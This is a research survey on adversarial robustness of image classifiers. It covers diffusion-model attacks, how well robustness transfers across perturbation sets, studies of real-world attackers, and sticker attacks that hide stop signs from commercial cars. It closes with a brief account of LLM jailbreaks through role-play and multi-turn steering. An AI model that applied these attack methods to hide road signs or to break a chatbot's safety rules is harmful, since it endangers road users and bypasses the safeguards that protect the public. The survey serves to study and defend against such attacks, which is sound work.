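A ReLU network bends a straight line only at certain points, so each layer turns the line into a chain of straight pieces. A program can follow each piece exactly, but a large network produces too many to track. Mirman's method, ApproxLine, keeps some pieces exact and encloses others in boxes, like those used in interval bound propagation. If the final pieces and boxes all lie on the correct side of the decision boundary, the classifier gives the right label along the whole path. A probabilistic version bounds how much of the path gets the right label, which is useful when a few images on the path are misclassified.

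Mirman and colleagues verified non-trivial properties of paths that earlier methods, which enclose the whole curved set in one convex shape, could not handle. But a path covers only one way of turning an object and none of the images slightly to either side. The work appeared as *Robustness Certification with Generative Models* at PLDI, a programming languages conference, in 2021.

*Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* took on a full region of latent vectors instead of a line. Generators often end in sigmoid functions, smooth S-shaped curves that keep pixel values between 0 and 1, and verifiers built for the straight pieces of ReLU approximate these curves poorly. The paper's solution is to refine the approximation only where it causes trouble:

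1. Enclose each sigmoid curve in a simple region with straight edges.
2. Search for an image in the set that the classifier gets wrong. If none exists even with these loose regions, the proof is complete.
3. If the search finds one, run the real network on it. A real error disproves robustness.
4. If the error is an artefact of a loose region, tighten that region to exclude it and search again.

Unlike randomized smoothing, this method involves no sampling and no chance of a false certificate. But it scales less well, because each extra layer in the generator or the classifier makes the search harder. The experiments used MNIST and CIFAR-10.

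### Diffusion models: sharp images, vague limits

Image generators improved a great deal after 2020. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and it creates a picture by starting from pure noise and removing it in many small steps. These pictures are much sharper and more varied than those from the generators used in 2020, and researchers soon used diffusion models for attacks.

The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes the standard method for attacking image classifiers with diffusion models, and credits DiffAttack, by Chen and colleagues, as the first use of a diffusion model to craft adversarial examples. The attack runs the model's denoising process backwards to find a noisy latent from which the model would recreate the original photograph (DDIM inversion). It then adjusts the latent to raise the classifier's loss, using the gradient of that loss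 through the denoising steps. Two penalties act on the model's attention maps, which record how parts of the picture relate to each other and to a text description. One changes how the picture relates to the description, to mislead the classifier, and the other preserves the picture's structure.

S(x) is hard to write down for this attack because the final image depends on the weights of the two penalties, the number and size of the steps, and how much noise the inversion adds. Together these settings keep the image fairly close to the original, but none of them is a radius, and changing any of them gives a different set. According to the survey, a later method by Chen and colleagues uses a form of PGD on the latents of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model. An explicit limit on the latent gives a definite set but doesn't make it easy to interpret.

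The size of the latent is part of the reason. Wong and Kolter's CIFAR-10 generator had 512 latent dimensions for 3,072 colour values, so it could not produce most pictures. Stable Diffusion's latent has 16,384 dimensions for a 512 × 512 pixel picture, and DDIM inversion finds a starting latent for almost any photograph, so the generator itself excludes very little. Only the distance between latents can keep a photograph of a dog out of the perturbation set for a photograph of a cat, and nobody has shown which distance does that for every photograph.

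Some attacks start from a text description of what the picture should show instead of an original image. The set then contains every image that fits the description, and only a person can judge whether an image belongs. *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (2025) compares several such methods. Two earlier diffusion attacks, AdvDiff and SD-NAE, still worked well against DiffPure, a defence that adds noise to each input and uses a diffusion model to clean it. This is unsurprising, since their images already have high probability under a diffusion model and the cleaning has little to remove. But the paper warns that this need not be an advantage, because the pictures suggest "uncontrollable semantic deviations". If a picture that should show a dog no longer does, a classifier that doesn't label it a dog may be correct.

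A failed image from an older generator is often visibly blurred or broken, but a diffusion model can produce a convincing photograph of the wrong thing, which is harder to notice. A high attack success rate therefore means little unless people check the labels.

Certificates also require much more computation with diffusion models. Wong and Kolter's certificate needed 10,000 generated images for each test photograph. A diffusion model that takes 50 steps per image would need 500,000 runs of a large network to produce them. Formal verification would have to cover all 50 steps at once, and verifying even small generators is already difficult with existing verifiers.

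Diffusion models have had a more measurable effect on defences, where they supply extra training images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) combined such images with training the classifier's internal features to resemble those of a diffusion model. The combination consistently improved robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The main test was AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks inside norm balls.

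## 2019 to 2026: does robustness to one set carry over to others?

A deployed classifier will meet changes that its designers never modelled. A convenient perturbation set would still be worth training on if the protection carried over to those changes. With no transfer, accuracy on the new changes is the same as after ordinary training. With partial transfer, it is higher but still well below what direct training on those changes would achieve. Training on the convenient set can also reduce accuracy on the new changes to below that of an ordinarily trained network.

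Earlier experiments had shown signs of all these outcomes. Training against ℓ∞ noise did little to improve robustness to rotation on photographs and reduced it on digits. Wasserstein training helped mainly with blur, and the evidence that ℓ∞ robustness transferred to Wasserstein attacks came from a weak test.

### Attacks held back for testing

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) measured transfer more systematically. Kang, Sun and colleagues adversarially trained 48 networks on ImageNet-100, using eight kinds of attack at different strengths. Their summary score covers six attacks: ℓ1 noise, elastic warping, and adversarial versions of JPEG compression, fog, snow and Gabor noise (a pattern of striped patches).

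Some attacks are harder to withstand than others, so they scaled each accuracy by what direct training can achieve. For an attack A at six sizes ε₁ to ε₆, the score is

UAR(A) = 100 × Σ accuracy(A, εₖ) / Σ best(A, εₖ),

where best(A, εₖ) is the highest accuracy that any of their networks trained on A itself reached at that size. A score near 100 means that a network does about as well as if it had trained on the attack.

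| Training (radius on the 0–255 scale) | Accuracy on unchanged images (%) | Score against ℓ∞ noise | Average score on the six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, radius 1 | 86.2 | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| ℓ∞, radius 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, radius 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, radius 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, radius 2,400 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Robustness transferred only partially. Training against ℓ∞ noise tripled the average score, but past a radius of about 8 the networks overfitted and became less robust to the six attacks. Even at the largest radius, their average score stayed above that of ordinarily trained networks. ℓ2 training transferred best, though one of the six attacks is itself norm-bounded, which may favour it.

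The size of the test attack also matters. A network trained on ℓ2 noise seemed to withstand small elastic warps, but larger ones showed that its robustness did not carry over to warping. Testing at a single small radius could therefore have wrongly suggested that it did.

### Balls that contain other digits

A large radius can also lead to errors that ordinary robustness scores don't count. If the ball around an image of a 3 is big enough to contain an image of a 5, a network that answers "3" everywhere in the ball counts as robust, although it gets the 5 wrong. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call such a 5 an invariance-based adversarial example, because the network's answer stays the same when the correct label changes.

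They tried to make such images from MNIST digits. For each of 100 test digits, a program slightly rotated and shifted training images of other digits, found the closest one, and changed the test digit to look more like it, within the allowed distance. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled the altered digits, mixed with unmodified ones. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a label different from the original.

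At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, the program succeeded on 21% of the digits and the hand edits on 26%. At 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%. Under a limit on the number of changed pixels (the ℓ0 norm), the program succeeded on 55%, typically by changing about 25 of the 784 pixels. The labellers agreed almost unanimously on the unmodified digits, so the alterations caused the label changes.

These results limit how robust a correct classifier can be. If 37 of 100 balls of radius 0.4 contain a digit that people read differently from the one at the center, a classifier that always agrees with people must change its answer within each of those 37 balls, so its certified accuracy on that sample can't exceed 63%. Yet Zhang and colleagues had certified a network at 87% accuracy for the same radius, so some of the certified balls must contain digits that the network labels differently from people.

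Tramèr and colleagues ran that network on their 100 images. It assigned the original label to 96% of them, but its labels matched those of the human labellers on only 63% (the paper's introduction says 60%). On the hand-edited digits, they matched 12% of the time. The proof behind the certificate is correct, but the perturbation set it covers includes images that people label differently from the original.

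Adversarial training has the same effect. On the successful images at radius 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people 33% of the time, and a network trained with PGD at that radius never did. Those percentages come from only about 20 images, so the trend across training radii is more convincing. Agreement fell as the training radius grew, and even networks trained at radii below 0.1 did worse than an undefended one. The excessive invariance extends beyond the training radius, although protection against noise mostly stops there.

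Natural photographs have the same weakness in principle. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, and showed that random noise of exactly the same ℓ2 size is invisible when added to the original. But they demonstrated the harm only on MNIST, because no ImageNet network was robust at radii large enough to cause it.

They also prove that a distance which always agrees with human labels is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Such a distance would place every picture of a cat closer to every other cat than to any dog. With one labelled example per class, you could then classify any picture by choosing the nearest example. The result applies to Wasserstein and perceptual distances as well as norms. It doesn't rule out useful perturbation sets, because these only have to exclude other classes near x and don't have to place all cats close together. But building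 a set that covers every harmless change and no harmful one would take as much knowledge as building a perfect classifier.

### Photographs that nobody altered

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) examined whether robustness to synthetic changes helps with photographs that differ naturally from the training data. They evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. The natural tests included ImageNetV2 (a newly collected copy of the ImageNet test set), ObjectNet (photographs of objects in a variety of scenes) and video frames.

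A more accurate model usually does better on new photographs too, whether or not anyone trained it for robustness. To separate the two effects, Taori's group fitted a curve β that predicts accuracy on the new photographs from accuracy on the standard test, using only models with no special robustness training. A model's effective robustness is

ρ = accuracy on the new photographs − β(accuracy on the standard test).

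Suppose ordinary models that score 76% on the standard test typically score 64% on the new photographs. A model that scores 76% on the standard test and 66% on the new photographs then has an effective robustness of 2 points. Since a method could raise effective robustness while lowering both accuracies, they also measured relative robustness, the change in a model's accuracy on the new photographs when it gets the extra training.

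For most methods, robustness did not transfer. The curve fitted ImageNetV2 almost perfectly (r² = 1.00) and ObjectNet nearly as well (0.95), and models trained for robustness mostly lay on it. Synthetic robustness scores at best weakly predicted natural robustness. Training on much more data was the main exception, but its effects were small and inconsistent. The best such models gained 1.1 to 2.1 points of effective robustness, while one trained on 300 million images lost 0.23.

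The result was different for video frames, where models trained against ℓp noise gave more stable answers than ordinary models with similar accuracy. Neighbouring frames look nearly the same to a person, yet a classifier may label one correctly and the next wrongly. Taori's group scored each model on the worst frame in a short stretch of video, a test that resembles a small norm ball without artificial noise. The advantage of the models trained against ℓp noise, called effective robustness, averaged 6.7 points on one video collection and 4.9 on the other.

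But the training had also lowered their accuracy. Among ResNet-50 networks, a common design, relative robustness averaged −8.5 points on the first collection and −0.7 on the second. The experiment therefore shows partial transfer if ordinary accuracy is controlled for, but harm otherwise. The comparison without that control matters more to someone choosing a model to deploy.

### When the test resembles the training

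Robustness to one synthetic change can also carry over to others, and much of the research on corruptions relies on such results. The usual test is ImageNet-C, which applies Hendrycks and Dietterich's 15 corruptions to ImageNet. Researchers avoid training on these corruptions and instead augment the training images with other random edits. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, suspected that this precaution was too weak because the edits can resemble the corruptions. Overlaying several shifted copies of a picture, for example, looks much like motion blur. Networks trained on such geometric edits did better on motion blur, but those trained on colour edits did not.

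To test this generally, they described each edit or corruption t by its average effect on a neural network's features:

f(t) = average over images x of [features(t(x)) − features(x)].

The minimal sample distance between an augmentation method and a corruption is the distance from the corruption's average f to the nearest f among 100,000 edits sampled from the method. It uses the nearest edit because a network can learn to handle a corruption from a few similar training images. When Mintun's group trained a network on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, which sets scattered pixels to extreme values, error on impulse noise stayed low until the noise made up very little of the mixture.

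They trained networks with each of the 512 combinations of nine basic edits. For 12 of the 15 corruptions on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between this distance and the network's error was above 0.6. They then built ten new corruptions, including checkerboards and sparkles, that were as unlike those in ImageNet-C as possible but equally difficult for a network with ordinary training.

| Error (%) | ImageNet-C | New corruptions | Gain over baseline, ImageNet-C | Gain over baseline, new corruptions |
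|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |

AugMix, which combines many kinds of edit, kept about 60% of its gain on the ten new corruptions, while Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches, kept about an eighth. Without two of the new corruptions, Patch Gaussian's error would have been 57.2%, against 57.4% for the baseline. Five other models that did not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent drop, so the new corruptions are not simply harder. Robustness to some corruptions carries over partly to others, and how much depends heavily on how similar they are.

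The best evidence that learned perturbation sets generalize comes from three corruptions that Wong and Kolter held out. This evidence is weakened because all three are among the extra corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied for validation, which Mintun and colleagues consider too similar to the main 15 to test generalization. Training on fog, blur and pixelation may have prepared the networks for spatter but not for a checkerboard. The comparison between methods is still fair, since all of them were tested on the same corruptions.

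Similarity may also explain a disagreement about whether robustness to synthetic changes carries over to real changes in photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues had reached a more favourable conclusion than Taori's group, but the two groups used different collections. Mintun's group suggest that the synthetic and real changes may have been more alike in one study than in the other, though they did not test this on real photographs.

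### Nineteen hand-written generators

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal formally defined the problem in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022). They call an adversary unforeseen if its perturbation set strictly contains the one used in training. A larger ball of the same kind fits this definition, but most new threats do not. For example, a set of elastic warps need not contain the noise in an ℓ∞ ball.

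Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues covered such cases in 2023, when they rewrote *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* around 19 attacks, 18 of them new. Each attack is a differentiable program A that changes an image x according to a list of numbers δ, and its perturbation set is

S(x) = {A(x, δ) : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε}.

This is the form of Wong and Kolter's learned sets, with a hand-written program in place of the trained generator. It needs no paired photographs, and anyone can read exactly what the program does. PGD searches over δ as it would over a latent vector. The main score averages accuracy over eight of the attacks:

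- Wood overlays rings like those in timber, and δ distorts the waves that draw them.
- Glitch greys the image, cuts it into horizontal bars and shifts the colour channels within each bar.
- JPEG alters the numbers in which the compressed format stores the image.
- Gabor overlays striped noise.
- Kaleidoscope overlays coloured polygons and adjusts their colours and borders.
- Pixel controls how coarse the image looks in each block.
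- Elastic warps the image smoothly.
- Snow adjusts the brightness of individual snowflakes.

Gradient search works well on these sets. In one comparison, 1,000 random tries per image left accuracy at 74.1%, while gradient search lowered it to 7.2%. Engstrom and colleagues had found the reverse for rotations and shifts, but their attacker controlled only three numbers.

Human raters classified 91.2% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 95.4% of the originals, so the attacks mostly preserve the labels. Accuracy was lowest on Glitch images, at 80.2%, and raters marked 16% of them as corrupted or ambiguous.

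| ImageNet network | Unchanged images (%) | ℓ∞ noise, radius 4/255 (%) | Average of the eight attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| ResNet-50, ℓ∞ training | 54.5 | 38.9 | 10.0 |
| ResNet-50, ℓ2 training | 56.1 | 34.1 | 13.9 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, no adversarial training | 87.3 | 0.0 | 19.2 |
| ViT-base, ℓ∞ training | 76.8 | 57.1 | 25.8 |
| DINOv2-large, no adversarial training | 86.1 | 15.3 | 27.7 |

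Robustness from norm-ball training again carried over partially, and ℓ2 training again did better than ℓ∞ training on the same network, ResNet-50. But newer networks with no adversarial training scored higher than both ResNet-50s and had much higher ordinary accuracy. DINOv2, a large vision model pretrained without labels, scored highest.

Combining methods helped more than enlarging the ball. On CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ training at radius 8/255 scored 41.4%, and adding PixMix augmentation raised this to 47.4%. ℓ∞ training at a smaller radius on a huge set of images from a diffusion model reached 51.5%. A method that learns what noise to add to protect against several norms at once reached 51.1%. Kaufmann and colleagues describe this last result as a rise from 21.4% for the best norm-ball network, but their table includes one at 39.8%, so the gain is about 11 points, not 30.

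Perceptual training had a smaller advantage, scoring 26.2% on ImageNet-100 compared with 25.0% for ℓ2 training. Adding the Dai group's penalty on variation in the network's high-level features raised the score to 29.5% but lowered accuracy on unchanged images from 75.0% to 69.4%.

All these scores are averages over attacks. An attacker who could choose among the eight would do better, and could reduce DINOv2's accuracy to 14.2% (its accuracy against snow alone) or lower.

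### Random snow and chosen snow

Kaufmann's group also ran their attacks with random values of δ instead of searching for damaging ones. This separates the effect of the type of change from the effect of the attacker's search.

| ResNet-50 training | ImageNet-C error score (lower is better) | Accuracy, random δ (%) | Accuracy, optimized δ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.7 | 55.2 | 1.6 |
| AugMix | 65.7 | 59.1 | 3.5 |
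| DeepAugment | 61.1 | 60.2 | 3.0 |
| ℓ∞ adversarial | 85.1 | 40.6 | 10.0 |
| ℓ2 adversarial | 89.0 | 43.2 | 13.9 |

Training with random augmentations helped mainly with other random changes and did little against optimized ones. Adversarial training made the network worse than an ordinary one on random snow but better on snow that an attacker had tuned. Training against worst-case changes in one set therefore carried over, in part, to worst-case changes in very different sets.

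The ℓ∞-trained network did worse on random changes because it was much less accurate on unchanged images. The random changes lowered its accuracy by only 13.9 points, compared with 20.9 for the ordinary network. As with the video frames, adversarial training made the network's answers more stable but less often correct.

### Pretrained models under a stronger attack

DINOv2's first place depends on the attack. Its accuracy under PGD hardly changed as the ℓ∞ radius grew, from 16.7% at 2/255 to 14.4% at 8/255, which usually means the attack's search is getting stuck. When Kaufmann's group switched to stronger attacks from AutoAttack, accuracy fell to 0.0% at every radius. For the ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50 at 4/255, the same switch lowered accuracy only from 38.9% to 33.8%.

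They reported this check for ℓ∞ noise but not for the eight attacks in the main score, which also rely on ordinary PGD. DINOv2's score of 27.7% may therefore be too high, and the adversarially trained ViT, which scored 2 points lower, may be more robust.

*Robustness Tokens* (2025) confirms the weakness in six versions of DINOv2, which kept between 0.3% and 1.9% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack. Its defence gives the model extra input tokens trained against PGD. The defended versions scored 24.2% to 60.1%, with larger models gaining most. The paper says the attacks were crafted on the original models. If the defended models were tested on those same images, the test was easier than a new attack on each defended model. The paper calls the result generalization to different attacks, but AutoAttack differs from PGD in how it searches and does not necessarily allow new kinds of change to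 the image.

*Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) distinguishes robustness to a change of norm from robustness to different attack algorithms within the same norm ball. It compares adversarial training with purification, which cleans each image before classifying it. Adversarial training, including the perceptual kind, protected mainly against the attacks used in training, while purification held up better when the norm changed. Adversarial training was more dependable against different attack algorithms within one ℓ∞ ball. The paper proposes its own purification method, so its comparison across norms needs independent confirmation.

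*Generalist++* (2025) reports that its form of adversarial training consistently beat other forms on corrupted CIFAR images that none of them had trained on. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) still describes data augmentation as a dominant approach that consistently improves corruption robustness. Mintun's results also show an improvement, but the gain on standard corruptions can shrink to almost nothing on unfamiliar ones.

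*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) studies which choices of architecture, pretraining and training method improve robustness to unseen perturbations. It adapts models using ℓ∞ attacks and tests them on 23 kinds of synthetic perturbation across six datasets. The paper acknowledges a remaining gap with the real world. It describes Taori's weak correlation between synthetic and natural robustness as a finding about models trained from scratch, leaving open whether it also holds for pretrained models.

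The method in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) relies less on robustness carrying over from one attack to another. It updates a trained model as new attacks appear, so the first version doesn't have to withstand all of them. The defender still has to notice each new attack and be able to generate examples of it for training.

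## 2022 to 2026: how deployed systems fail, and which threat models describe it

Most of the experiments on transfer gave the attacker the network's weights, as many attempts as needed and a starting image. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) had already said it was unclear how this standard threat model applies to deployed vision systems or to models in other fields. From 2022 on, several groups studied this question at companies and in spam filters and cars.

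### Attackers who guess

In July 2022, researchers and practitioners met at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, to discuss the security of machine learning. Kathrin Grosse opened the meeting with a survey in which practitioners, when asked whether they protected their models, replied "Why do so?" Several people from industry remarked that real attackers guess. *Ares* (2022) cites an earlier survey in which most organizations knew about adversarial examples but considered the subject "futuristic".

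For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, including staff from Meta and the security firm Norton, looked for evidence from industry of real attacks. They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and found no incident that involved an adversarial example or a gradient. A cybersecurity company then gave them data from its deep-learning detector for phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 phishing pages, so human experts had to sort them. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. The team examined a small group of the others and found simple tricks that attackers have used for decades.

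This sample can't establish whether any attackers compute gradients, because it contains only pages that left the detector uncertain. It would miss a page that an attacker had optimized until the detector accepted it with high confidence. Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they cannot yet prove their title's claim that real attackers don't compute gradients. The pages do show that attackers can make a modern detector uncertain without using gradients.

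A perturbation set describes few of these pages, because it needs an original input x with a known label, and a phisher doesn't have to start from one. The phisher can use any page that persuades the victim. Gilmer and colleagues described the same freedom for spammers in 2018.

The second case study was Facebook's spam filter, which has four layers. The upper layers don't necessarily use machine learning, and they stop attacks at scale, including those that send many variants of a message to learn from the filter's responses. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which little of the traffic reaches. Because the filter's response is delayed and depends on several layers, a spammer may not know which layer blocked a message, or even that a model was involved. A certificate for the last layer's network would therefore cover only a small part of the filter.

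The third was a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a hidden detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and was the last to submit, while the third-placed team needed 608 and was the first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Researchers usually measure the effort of such an attack in queries, but Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that time matters more.

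They also reviewed the 88 papers on adversarial machine learning that appeared at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human labour. Even "white-box" had no fixed meaning, since the attacker knows both the model and its training data in some papers but only the model in others.

Three years later, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still argues that gradient attacks are impractical against systems that detect network intrusions, because outsiders can't see or query the model. That argument suits the paper's own proposal, which avoids the overhead of a dedicated defence. But the paper also raises a problem that doesn't depend on the proposal, which is that the features of network traffic constrain one another. For example, the total number of bytes must equal the number of packets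 times their average size. A norm ball that lets all three numbers vary independently consists almost entirely of records that no network could produce.

### What outsiders can reach

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 271 people who work with AI models what outsiders can do to their systems. Between April and July 2023, each participant filled in an anonymous questionnaire about a single project. Of the participants, 32.8% let outsiders submit inputs and see the outputs, while 25.1% gave outsiders no access to inputs, outputs, training data or the model.

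PGD, as most robustness papers run it, needs control over the input and a copy of the model. Outsiders had both in 4.1% of cases, and had control over the input, with or without a copy of the model, in 34.6%. These percentages are of all participants, including those who left some questions blank, so the true figures may be somewhat higher.

White-box testing is still useful even though the figure is low. A network that withstands every attacker who has its weights also withstands those who don't, and a certificate holds whatever the attacker knows. Assuming that attackers have the weights becomes a problem when the resulting defence lowers ordinary accuracy or takes money away from more likely threats. Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that stop only poorly informed attackers, because such attackers are more common.

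White-box knowledge may also be easier to get than 4.1% suggests. Almost half of the participants (48.1%) fine-tune models that someone else made. If the original model is public, an attacker can compute an attack on it that may transfer to the fine-tuned version.

Attackers without a copy of the model can still search by trial and error. Grosse and colleagues compared the number of queries that published attacks need with the number that deployed systems allow.

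| Queries by outsiders | Published attacks that need this many | Systems that allow this many (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.5 |
| Fewer than 100 | 2 | 15.5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 8 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 7.4 |
| More than 100,000 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Unlimited | – | 15.6 |

The remaining 19.1% did not answer. Apart from the very largest budgets, most of the attacks fall in the range that practitioners reported least often, which Grosse and colleagues take as a mismatch between research and practice. The mismatch is smaller than it looks, because an attack that needs a few hundred queries also works on every system that allows more. The last four rows add up to about 29% of systems. An attack that needed only a few queries could reach at most 44%.

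Papers also assumed generous access to training data. In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts the examples a model learns from. In 13 of the 16 poisoning papers covered by an earlier review, the attacker altered between 10% and 30% of those examples. The team estimated that fewer than 11% of participants drew that share of their data from public sources, where an outsider might tamper with it. Perturbation sets don't describe this kind of attack, because it happens before the model receives the input x.

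The participants volunteered through LinkedIn, Slack groups and personal contacts, and three-quarters worked for companies based in Europe or North America. They described the access their companies grant, but a thief or dishonest employee may have more.

### Stickers on a stop sign

Road signs were among the first physical targets of this research. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial recognition system. Later studies mostly tested academic models, and those that used a real car tested only one. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested published attacks on four recent car models, each from one of the 15 best-selling brands in the United States.

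They tested hiding attacks, in which stickers on a real sign are meant to stop the car from recognizing it. They used the three published methods that had already transferred between models in physical tests: RP2 (the sticker attack of Eykholt and colleagues), SIB and FTE. The carmakers' networks are secret, so the team computed each attack on two public object detectors, which gave six sets of stickers. Two of the cars recognized stop signs and three recognized 25 mph speed-limit signs. Pairing each sticker set with these five car-and-sign pairs gave 30 combinations, and the team drove each one three times.

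Of the 30 combinations, 28 failed every time. The other two worked every time, and both hid the stop sign from the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. FTE had the highest published success rate, 89.8%, and had fooled an unidentified commercial car in its original tests, but it failed on all four cars.

The average does not show what a determined attacker could do. On the one vulnerable stop-sign system, two of the six sets of stickers worked, and an attacker could find out which by renting that car for an afternoon. Affecting all traffic at a junction would be much harder.

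### A car that remembers

Wang and colleagues looked for a reason in how cars use their detectors. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, took the sign away and waited for up to a minute. Then they drove past the place where the sign had been. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. These cars keep a sign in memory after recognizing it once, until they have passed its location.

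This memory changes what the attacker has to achieve. Let x₁, …, x_T be the camera's views of the sign as the car approaches, and let δ be the sticker. To hide the sign, the attacker needs a single δ that makes the detector miss it in every view, whereas making the car register a sign that isn't there takes a false detection in only one view. The standard norm-ball evaluation tests neither condition, since it lets the attacker choose a new δ for every image and scores the images one at a time.

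Suppose that the approach consists of m stretches, each long enough for the car to memorize a sign, and that the attack succeeds in any one stretch with probability f. Treating the stretches as independent, the chance of success over the whole approach is

- fᵐ for hiding a sign, and
- 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ for making a false one appear.

With f = 0.5 and m = 5, these are 3.1% and 96.9%, so an attack that fools the detector half the time rarely achieves the first purpose but almost always achieves the second.

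Wang's team applied a more general version of this formula, in which f can vary with distance, to outdoor measurements of printed stickers. They assumed speeds of 25 to 35 mph and memorization times of up to one second.

| Hiding attack | Detector used to design it: average over distances (%) | Same detector: whole approach (%) | Six other detectors: average over distances (%) | Six other detectors: whole approach (%) | Successes on commercial cars |
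|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8 | 6.6 | 42.6 | 14.5 | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 87.1 | 45.1 | 38.9 | 12.4 | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 47.5 | 5.2 | 35.7 | 11.0 | 0 of 10 |

Even with full knowledge of the detector, two of the three attacks rarely hid a sign for the whole approach. Multiplying the success rates for each stretch may underestimate how often an attack hides the sign throughout, because the same sticker appears in every stretch and a detector that misses the sign once is likely to miss it again. The figures for other detectors average about 13%, which is close to the result on real cars, and Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that memory is a major cause of the attacks' failures.

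Their own tests make this explanation less certain. The only car that the stickers fooled has the memory, while the only car without it recognized the stop sign in all 18 attacked runs. Something else must have protected that car, perhaps a detector too different from the public ones for the attack to transfer. Two successes in 30 are also too few to distinguish a rate of 7% from one of 13%.

The low test speed probably made the stickers less likely to work. For safety, the team drove at 5 mph, starting about 50 metres from the sign, so each approach took around 22 seconds. At 30 mph it would take less than four. If a sticker has a 90% chance of working in each second, its chance of success under the formula is 10% over 22 seconds and 66% over four. The commercial tests also left out false signs, the kind of attack that memory makes easier. In the team's calculation for SIB on other detectors,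 false-sign attacks succeeded 64.2% of the time and hiding attacks 12.4%.

### Goal, knowledge and access

Official guidance has moved towards describing the whole attacker. In March 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a taxonomy of attacks. In it, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, classify each attack by the type of system, the stage of its life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In these terms, the sticker attack looks like this:

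- System: predictive AI, which classifies or estimates, as opposed to generative AI.
- Stage: deployment, after training is complete.
- Goal: a violation of integrity, since the car should give the wrong output but otherwise keep working.
- Capabilities and access: the attacker can put stickers on a sign but can't touch the car.
- Knowledge: public detectors, but not the one in the car.

A perturbation set S(x) specifies only part of the fourth line. Two attackers with the same S(x) can differ in everything else, and the survey and the car tests suggest that these differences often determine whether an attack works. But nothing in the taxonomy replaces S(x). A company claiming that its camera resists stickers still has to say how large the stickers may be and where they may go.

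The taxonomy also covers poisoning, theft of private data and supply-chain attacks. Vassilev's team note that the effect of an attack can depend on weaknesses in the surrounding infrastructure as well as in the model. They do not recommend a particular level of acceptable risk, because that depends too much on the application.

Their account of how dangerous altered images are in practice is more alarming than the evidence from deployed systems. Their introduction describes cars swerving into oncoming lanes and stop signs being mistaken for speed limit signs as "well-known cases". Researchers staged such cases as demonstrations, which prove that a failure is possible on the system tested. Wang's results show how poorly a demonstration on one system can predict what happens on another.

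### Text without a distance

The missing S(x) is much harder to specify for language models. In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain why image researchers wanted a distance. A classifier's correct answer depends on its input, so replacing a picture of a cat with one of a dog is not an interesting attack, and limiting the attacker to a small ball around the cat picture rules it out. But the rule that a chatbot must not give instructions for building a weapon applies to every input, so an attacker trying to break it, in a jailbreak, doesn't need to stay close to any particular input.

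The perturbation set is then every possible text, a simple definition that offers little help in testing. Text is discrete, so an attacker can't change it in small steps along a gradient, as PGD does with pixels. Automated searches tend to produce gibberish, and people still find stronger attacks by hand, such as asking the model to play a role or steering it gradually over several turns. A failed search is therefore even weaker evidence of safety for text than for images.

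Deciding whether an answer is harmful often takes judgement, so scoring is also harder than checking whether a classifier mislabelled a picture. Researchers commonly leave this to another language model, which can be wrong or open to attack. Many leading models are closed, and their makers update them without notice, so outside researchers cannot repeat an experiment on the same version.

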